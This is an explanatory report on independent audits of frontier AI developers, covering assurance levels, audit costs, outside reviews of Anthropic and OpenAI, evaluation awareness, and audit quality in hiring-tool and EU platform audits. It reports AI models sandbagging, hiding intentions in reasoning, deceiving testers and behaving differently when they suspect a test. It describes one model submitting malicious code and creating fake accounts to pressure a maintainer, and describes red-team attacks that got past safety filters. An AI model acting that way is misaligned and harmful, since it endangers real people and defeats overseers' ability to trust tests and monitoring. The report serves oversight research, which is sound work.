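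Working on the company's premises is another way to combine deep access with security. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment for staff from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of that promise.

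### Testing the model and its safeguards

For the ransomware claim, the auditor would first test the model with its safeguards off, to see whether it can write ransomware at all. Skilled attackers would then try to get past the safeguards, within the effort the contract allows. The result would be a list of the attacks that worked, how long each took, and what the attacker needed to know.

A last test would check whether the company notices a customer who spreads the work over several accounts, as criminals have already done. Special treatment, such as permission to send thousands of questions an hour, helps an auditor test the filters, but for this test the auditor has to look like any other customer. The auditor therefore needs a promise that the company will not sue over a breach of its terms of use.

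Auditors need to choose their own methods, because an auditor that only repeats the company's tests will probably miss whatever the company missed. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early versions and asked them to use their own methods.

Testing most often fails because the testers don't try hard enough or lack the right tools. A model's results depend partly on its harness, the software that lets it run programs and use other tools. OpenAI found that the choice of harness materially changed GPT-5.5's results on simulated computer networks. A model may also "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it can. The company may have trained the model on the auditor's questions, so Brundage and colleagues suggest planting distinctive strings of text in the tests. If a later model can reproduce those strings, it has probably been trained on the tests.

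### Records and interviews

If the filter passes its tests, the auditor still needs to know whether the company will keep it in place. Release checklists, incident reports and decision logs might show that a manager loosened it after customers complained that it refused harmless requests, or that the company already knows of a criminal who got past it. Security records show who can copy the model's weights. The auditor uses these records to learn whether the company follows its own rules, at least in the cases examined.

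The main danger is that the company chooses what the auditor sees. Auditors can reduce this risk by picking records at random and comparing public documents with private ones. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Interviews help the auditor learn what the records omit. People in safety, security, policy and product teams can explain how decisions are really made, and an engineer might mention that nobody switched the filter on for the company's internal tools. But staff may worry about their jobs, and managers may choose who gets interviewed. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and, for the most demanding audits, cash rewards.

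### Corrections, the report and repairs

The auditor then shows the company a draft, which is fair and helps catch outsiders' mistakes. For example, a product the auditor calls "unfiltered" may have been withdrawn months ago. The risk is that the company and the auditor start negotiating the conclusions as well as correcting the facts. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record along with the auditor's answers.

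The audit report should give the scope, anything left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. Directors, senior executives and sometimes regulators would get the full version. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

Companies can weaken this step by limiting what the auditor may say. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this problem by giving Apollo the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least tell whether a result was restricted.

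Companies can often repair faults before the report comes out, so a published audit may sound more favorable than the auditor's first findings. Early repairs are good for safety, but they hide how many faults the company had missed, which is worth knowing when judging the company. The report could state that number. The auditor should also test each repair with both the original attacks and new ones.

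### The four AI Assurance Levels

The value of a clean report depends on the depth of the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can see how deep an audit went.

| Level | Scope and duration | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Can it rule out deception by the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system; a few weeks to a few months | Ordinary interface to several versions, reasoning traces, filters that the auditor can switch off, a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | No |
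| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices; months at least | Partial view of internals, samples of training logs and data, incident records, safety cases, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | No, but it can catch negligence and selective reporting |
| AAL-3, high | The whole company; several years | Full internals, training data, safety-related internal messages, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most of it, but not the most sophisticated kinds |
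| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, including its hardware; continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, unannounced visits, several independent teams | That nobody has found an evasion technique unknown to the designers | Yes, if the deception is large enough to matter |

At AAL-1, the auditor of the ransomware claim could write, "In three weeks of testing we did not obtain working ransomware from the public chatbot." Readers would have to take the company's word that customers get the version the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit, but they think it is meaningful evidence compared with self-assessment alone.

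An AAL-2 auditor could also report that it had repeated a sample of the company's own ransomware tests and got the same results, checked that the tested model was the one being sold, and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. These checks would expose a company that had published only its best results, but they could easily miss an unfiltered version that the company had built for one customer and kept out of the sample.

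At AAL-3, the auditor could say that every known copy of the model, inside or outside the company, runs with the filter, and that an alarm will sound if this changes. Brundage and colleagues accept that a reader who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on this when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is for such readers, and its auditor could say that the hardware checks would have revealed an unfiltered copy even if the company had tried to hide it. Brundage and colleagues imagine AAL-4 being used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

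Even an AAL-4 auditor could not promise that the filter will withstand a trick nobody has thought of yet. Higher levels allow more thorough testing, but much of what they add is confidence that the company is telling the truth. That confidence is nearly all an auditor needs to accept a claim like "we have trained no other large model", but a company that honestly claims "our safeguards stop ransomware" can still be mistaken.

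In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though both were very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These could be defined, for example, as companies that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best.

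Two of OpenAI's pilots fall short of the description of AAL-2. Transluce's pilot is six weeks long, which is too short, and covers only OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo's is long enough, but even as first announced it covered only one kind of danger.

The levels describe the time, access and methods that go into an audit. Brundage and colleagues don't give a detection rate for any level, so a developer can't put "AAL-2" into the formula for the effective deployment threshold. More access should raise the detection rate, other things being equal, but a talented team may well find more in three weeks than a mediocre one would in three months.

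### What an audit costs

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain. Automation could make audits cheaper, although auditors might spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of when an audit is worth its price. There, release was not worthwhile without an audit, but an audit with an 80% detection rate produced an average gain of 0.49 units, about 16% of the benefit of releasing a sound system. On those numbers, a $1 million audit pays for itself if releasing a sound system is worth more than about $6 million. An audit with a 50% detection rate would not pay for itself however large that benefit was in dollars, because in that example a pass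 would still leave too much risk to justify release.

Developers may find it harder to spare the time for an audit than the money. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and a developer that releases new models every few months may not want to wait. In December 2026 six companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

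### Why findings expire

A late audit report may describe a system that has since changed, even if the model itself is the same. Sharkey and colleagues give the example that a model with no hacking ability might gain some if the developer put the manual for a hacking program into its standing instructions. They also point out that a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can do so once it can browse the web, because it can find a calculator. An auditor who tested that model offline would have correctly reported that it could not add them, but the finding would no longer hold once the model had web access.

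Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each aspect of a company about as often as it changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Filters and other settings can change at any time, so only automated monitoring can keep up with them. In the ransomware example, the auditor would suspend or downgrade the certificate after any material change to the model, the filter or the products it covers.

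Accountants have rules of thumb for how large an error must be to count as material, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent for changes in a model's abilities. If every small update triggered a review, the auditor would never finish, and the developer would soon stop reporting updates.

Statistics can help set the limit for some measurements. Suppose the auditor sends the chatbot 500 fresh ransomware requests every night, and the filter normally misses five. Chance alone would produce ten or more misses about one night in thirty, so an alarm set at ten would go off about once a month even if nothing had changed. Fifteen or more would happen by chance less than once in ten years, so an alarm at that level would almost certainly mean something had changed.

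Some monitoring does not need the company's help. A tool called stampr-AI uses the ordinary interface to look for changes in a model's "fingerprint", the statistical pattern of its answers. It can show that the model behind a product has changed, but not whether the new one is more dangerous, and it does not cover models that the company uses only internally. Nightly tests are also limited, because they include only the kinds of request that the auditor already knows about. If criminals invent a new way around the filter, the first sign may be an attack on a real victim.

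## What outside assessments have found and what changed as a result

An outside assessment makes deployment safer only if somebody acts on it. A company may ignore a flaw that a tester finds, or fix it without changing its release plans. The public record contains many findings, far fewer fixes, and hardly any cases in which an outside finding changed what a company released. In the clearest such case, the company's own staff had already noticed the problem.

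### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that, as of July, there was a low risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means behaving in ways their developer did not intend. It argues that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed, and that the faults Anthropic knows about should do little damage. Anthropic also considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that the company does not know about and that affects everything the model does. If one does, the report argues, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

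Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They started before Anthropic offered METR employee-like access and did not benefit from it. They could therefore judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but had to take the evidence on trust. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after Anthropic read the draft.

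METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. One model's limited capabilities give no assurance that a stronger successor will be safe, and Anthropic releases a stronger model every few months.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This doubt concerns the detection rate in the deployment formula.

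Anthropic has four reasons for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately tried to train models badly, its knowledge of how it trained these models, and tests of their behavior. It judges that each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Like repeated audits, the reasons together justify more confidence only if they can fail independently. But a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could make the behavioral tests misleading, and if earlier models had done the same, Anthropic's good experience with them would be misleading too. Anthropic could then underestimate the risk.

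Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review partly corrects the overly reassuring impression left by the public report, since readers now know that the missing examples make the monitoring look weaker, though not how much weaker.

In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents running out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The redactions were much heavier in the November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Deeper access had given METR more evidence,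 but it explained that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain.

METR published the October review about three months after the date Anthropic's risk estimate applied to. The review came too late to inform the decisions Anthropic had made in July, though it may be useful for later models.

### What earlier reviews of Anthropic changed

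A year earlier, METR had seen more. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here includes a model inserting hidden weaknesses into code, poisoning its successors' training data, or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for possible future obligations, and customers were already using the two models it covered, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

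METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months. METR began with a checklist of assumptions that Anthropic had to confirm or deny, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability and that METR knew of every unusual tool the model could use. One item concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought. A model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them instead of giving them up, which makes its written reasoning a poor guide to what it intends. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

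In that case, an outsider's question clearly led a company to correct a mistake about its own model. Other corrections followed. An early draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. The corrections changed Anthropic's argument but not the models. METR eventually agreed that the risk was low.

METR's review was a good test of whether Anthropic had reasoned carefully, but it gave METR little opportunity to catch a false answer. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's responses to the checklist, but by publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

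Two reviews in spring 2026 again led mainly to new drafts. In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and objected mainly that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the tests of its behavior. Anthropic sent a revised report, which METR also reviewed. In May METR (2026) published original and updated reviews of Anthropic's argument that the same model posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but a developer that relies on it to justify a release needs an adequate argument for it.

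In one case, a company discovered a serious incident while preparing for outside scrutiny. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

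### The review of OpenAI's open-weight model

In 2025 OpenAI planned to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can retrain a model once its weights are public, and the developer can't recall the copies, so a mistaken release can't be undone. OpenAI therefore retrained the model as a malicious user might, to see whether it would become dangerously good at biology, chemistry or hacking. METR (2025) and other outsiders reviewed the method. They received a draft paper with early results from an older model, a description of the training data and some transcripts, and met the researchers.

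OpenAI would consider only recommendations about drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, and only if its staff could carry them out within 14 business days using data they could obtain. An earlier version of these guidelines had also invited advice on safeguards. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. OpenAI reported that it had adopted 9. METR counted 8 as carried out, including 5 of the urgent ones, and the sixth urgent one as partly addressed. Some substantial changes concerned ProtocolQA, one of four biology tests. An existing OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert benchmark on the other three, so ProtocolQA could largely decide whether OpenAI classed a model as highly capable. METR asked for further checks on the test. An earlier version turned out to overstate models' scores, and OpenAI reran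 every model on a corrected one. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss extra training on laboratory instructions containing deliberate errors, so that the test would better reflect what a determined attacker could achieve.

The recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed was the most important for deciding whether to release a model. METR wanted to know what results would put a model in the "High" category. OpenAI first replied that it judged the evidence as a whole. It then said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or its reasons for them. OpenAI also had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, saying drafts were confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same.

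OpenAI published the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* when it released the models on August 5, 2025. Outside assessors had improved the measurements behind the decision to release them. But the assessors did not know the limit, so they could not tell whether the new results were well below it or whether any result would have stopped the release.

### Fixes after testing by outsiders and governments

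The clearest product fixes followed tests by the American and British government institutes, which OpenAI described in September 2025. The American institute, CAISI, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misleads the AI could, in some circumstances, have taken over the session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute, AISI, tested the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, using non-public versions of the model and non-public information. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and the company responded by changing the product, how it enforces its rules and how it trains the filters.

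Anthropic gave a similar account that month, saying it had let both institutes attack prototypes of its filters before using them. The institutes found several ways past the filters, including one general enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. These cases come closest to what an audit is supposed to achieve, because the testers found a fault and reported it privately, and the company changed the system. But these accounts come from the companies, which have more reason to publicize flaws they fixed than flaws they didn't.

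AISI's testers have also found that safeguards are getting harder to beat. Between two generations of models, the time they needed to find a general way around a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase. They still got past the defenses of every system they tested. Repeated testing may have helped improve safeguards, but companies were also investing in them for their own reasons, and nobody has separated the two effects.

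Few outside findings have visibly affected a release. In spring 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, internally or externally, because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem in the later version it released. Anthropic's staff had seen much the same behavior in other early versions, so the company might have made the change without Apollo. Apollo's advice applied only to the version it tested, not to the model that customers received.

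Assessments can themselves be dangerous, and testers sometimes have to fix their own systems as a result. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, an exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, but the episode revealed a serious fault in the model, and AISI has since tightened the isolation and monitoring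 of its tests.

### How often companies respond in public

Individual cases may give too favorable a picture, because successful ones are easier to find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, uses a broader sample. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, the researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning that they rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

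Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers counted a company as having responded only if it had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had credited the finding. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no such response. They could link 40 of the 211 findings to some effect on government policy, and only one of those 40 involved binding action.

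The 86% may include flaws that companies fixed, because a company would count as not having responded if it fixed a flaw quietly or announced the fix without naming the people who found the flaw. Companies can have decent reasons for silence, since describing a fix in detail may help attackers. If they had secretly fixed half of the 154 significant findings counted as having no response, the true share fixed would be 57%, compared with the 14% that the public can see. The study doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. It also omits findings that testers reported only in private, and companies may respond best to those.

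The figure measures how rarely an outsider can confirm that a company acted. A published report of a flaw is little help to a hospital deciding whether to deploy a model if the hospital can't learn whether the flaw is still there. The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the repairs.

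OpenAI adopted 9 of 17 recommendations for gpt-oss (53%), compared with 14% in the larger sample, but the two rates are hard to compare. OpenAI had asked for the advice and ruled out anything that would take longer than 14 business days, and a company can achieve a high rate by asking only for advice it is ready to take. In the larger sample, many evaluators had published findings that no company had requested, and some of the faults may have no known fix.

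### When a model recognizes the test

A test that finds no problems can mislead even a company that acts on every finding. In 2025, METR raised evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it, as a significant problem. It argued that a model might learn during training to recognize a test without any visible reasoning. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how such changes could make AI systems harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

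AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that in 96% of the cases AISI tested, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. AISI also warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

The 96% figure means that almost none of the test cases can stand in for ordinary use without further evidence, because a customer's request would not normally prompt the same suspicion. The model may also have had unspoken suspicions in the other 4%. The figure does not mean that the model was sure it was in a test, or that it faked its good behavior. It may have behaved just as it would have anyway, as a person who notices a security camera might.

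The value of a clean result depends on how the model behaves when it suspects a test. A pass from the earlier auditor lowers a 10% risk to 2.4%, and that figure still holds if a dangerous model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. But if suspicion leads dangerous models to hide their faults so well that the auditor catches only one in ten, a pass leaves the risk at 10%. The 96% is compatible with both possibilities.

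Anthropic has tried to measure the connection between a model's suspicion that it is being tested and its behavior. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, meaning that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. An auditor would also need to know whether those choices became better or worse, and by how much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company says almost nothing about this.

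In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 seems to have behaved worse partly because it thought its victims were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reached this conclusion for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

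Good behavior is harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested in this kind of exercise and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about the reason, which could be better training or a greater awareness of being tested. A newer model's clean result is evidence that it will treat customers well if the reason is better training, but it may not be evidence of that if the model behaved well because it recognized the test.

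A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less when it passes a test of ability. A model that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the exercise, but a failure might be deliberate. To assess behavior, auditors can look for evidence from ordinary use, where a model has less reason to be suspicious. METR recommended that Anthropic collect and document real incidents more thoroughly, share them with reviewers, and directly test how well its models can tell an evaluation from real use. Until somebody measures how much suspicion changes a model's behavior, a developer has to assume a low detection rate for hidden misalignment.

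## How and why audit quality varies

One auditor may catch a flaw that another misses, even when the model behaves the same in a test as in ordinary use. The auditors may differ in skill, in what the company let them see, or in what they counted as a flaw. Most of the evidence about these differences comes from hiring tools and online platforms, because laws in those areas have forced companies to publish enough audits for outsiders to compare.

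### Seven parts of audit quality

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. The systems varied in scope, the auditors' independence and access, professional standards, and what had to happen after the audit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) looked at nine industries and described auditors by their independence, resources, competence and access.

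Together, these lists suggest that audit quality has seven parts. Competence is whether the auditor has the right skills, access is what the company lets the auditor examine, and effort is the time, staff and computing power the auditor uses. Scope is the range of systems and risks the audit covers, and the criteria are the standards for passing. Independence is freedom from interests that could bias the result. Candor is how fully and truthfully the auditor reports its findings.

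An auditor can do well on most of these and still miss something important. NIST, a government agency with no product to sell, regularly tested facial recognition software but did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. As a result, Raji and colleagues point out, it missed for years that software could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Testing more often would not have helped, because the criteria did not include these differences.

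An auditor's strength in one area can also make it weaker in another. According to Stein and colleagues, a government body can be very independent but slow to move staff and money. An auditor chosen by the company it audits is more flexible but has a reason to be lenient, and an internal team has the best access but shares the company's interests. Stein and colleagues call these idealized types and did not measure how many faults each finds.

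Two auditors could therefore pass the same chatbot for quite different reasons, as in this invented example.

| Part | First auditor | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Experienced hackers | Accountants who know how to check company procedures |
| Access | The public chatbot | Internal records and staff |
| Effort | Two weeks | Four months |
| Scope | The chatbot's filters | How the company approves releases |
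| Criteria | Nobody obtains working ransomware | Staff followed the company's written policy |
| Independence | A charity pays | The company pays |
| Candor | Publishes every test | Publishes a one-page summary |

Two auditors could both be honest and correct in passing a system, yet provide evidence of different things. One pass might be evidence that the filters can withstand skilled attackers for two weeks. Another might be evidence that staff do what the policy requires, though the policy itself might be weak.

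### What auditors reported in 2022

*Who Audits the Auditors?* found that algorithm auditors worked in very different ways. The researchers sent a survey to 438 people at 189 organizations involved in algorithm auditing and interviewed ten leading figures. Only 7% of the auditors who responded used a standardized framework and set of tools, and the head of internal audit at a social media company told the researchers, "There are literally no standards". About three quarters of respondents checked the quality of the training data, but only about half examined the company's engineering process or whether people had a way to report harm.

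Custom methods are not necessarily worse. Reid Blackman, who runs the consultancy Virtue, pointed out that a system cannot satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose the one that suits the use. But readers could rarely see that choice, which may decide whether the system passes. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several auditors blamed confidentiality agreements with clients.

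Auditors also differed in their access. In the survey, 58% of contractors and 50% of outsiders with no contract said they lacked the data or technical access they needed, while none of the internal auditors did. Each group had fewer than 20 people, mostly in the United States, and they were describing their own work. The survey is evidence that practice varied, but it can't be used to judge which auditors were better at finding faults.

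### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, has allowed researchers to examine the audits themselves. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the share of each race and sex group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the law's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

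For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools, 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it lets employers decide whether it covers their tools. An employer with a bad result might also have kept it private to avoid a lawsuit, so published audits may look better than unpublished ones.

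For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every published audit they could find, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data instead. In one case, a random number generator produced the imaginary applicants' scores. Random scores come out about the same for every group, so a biased tool would get nearly the same result as a fair one.

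Auditors also disagreed on how to calculate the ratio. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants, 42% of Black applicants and 60% of a group that makes up 1.5% of all applicants. An auditor who compares Black applicants with the small group gets a ratio of 0.70, below the federal mark, while one who excludes the small group compares them with white applicants and gets 0.84, above the mark. By the law's definition no ratio can exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one higher ratio in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors differed on which groups could be used as the basis for comparison.

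The rule for passing would matter just as much. In an earlier collection of 13 reports, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An auditor who required most ratios to reach 0.8 would probably pass nearly every tool, while one who required all of them to reach it would fail about half.

Missing data could change the results even more. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If a tool selected a of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x other applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

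a / (n + x) and (a + x) / (n + x)

If a tool selected 90 of 200 Black applicants and half of the white applicants, the ratio of their selection rates would be 0.9. If another 100 applicants did not state their race, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This assumes that all the applicants with missing data belonged to a single group, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%. One auditor passed tools in audits that lacked this information for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

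*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people working under the law, which help explain the variation. Some prepared companies for audits, while others carried out audits, advised on improvements, or certified that others had audited properly. They disagreed on whether auditors should give advice. Some employers had another of their own departments do early audits and considered that independent enough. Agreements between employers and software vendors kept some auditors from getting the data they needed. One client had no records of applicants' gender and assumed that half were men. One auditor said they could easily pick the rows of a client's data that gave excellent results, but would not do so.

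The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a pair of government reviews of the same 32 published audits. The city's consumer and worker protection agency found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's staff later found at least 17 possible problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Both teams had the same documents, so access does not explain the gap. The Comptroller blamed the agency for not using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office, which are failures of effort and competence.

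### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for independent audits of whether they comply with it. People had long questioned the data that platforms published about themselves and called for someone to verify it (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). An auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023).

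KPMG (2025) compared 19 of the first audit reports under the Digital Services Act and found differences in areas such as the standards, metrics and data they used. The audits differed even though EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out nearly all of them, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, which also reports that many of the platforms were already these firms' clients or partners. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that EY alone audited five of the eight social media platforms in the first round.

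The clearest case concerns a rule on influencer advertising, which requires platforms to let users declare that a post is commercial. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audit reports on eight platforms. The auditors found all eight compliant, but they interpreted the duty differently and checked it with different degrees of rigor. Someone reading only their opinions would think the platforms had met the same standard. DSA Observatory also notes that most of the audit firms have experience mainly in financial and sustainability reporting, which does not necessarily prepare them to judge how a platform works.

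KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, found that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% in the second year of audits and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The platforms may have fixed their problems, the auditors may have become more lenient, or the scope may have changed. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* (2024) mentions that platforms had decided some provisions did not apply to them and treated those as out of scope. Suppose an auditor gives a platform positive opinions on 60 of 80 duties. If the platform then persuades the auditor that 10 of the other 20 do not apply, its share of positive opinions rises from 75% to 86% without any change in its conduct.

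X's first auditor, FTI Consulting (2024), was more critical than most. In an audit that ran from March 17 to August 26, 2024, it issued negative opinions on subjects that the European Commission was still investigating, including X's duty to manage the risks it poses to society. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), this broke with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish. X then hired BDO (2025) for its second audit. Of 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Comparing X's two reports cannot show which firm was stricter, because X may have changed between audits. Showing that would require two firms to audit the same platform over the same period.

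### What a pass means when auditors differ

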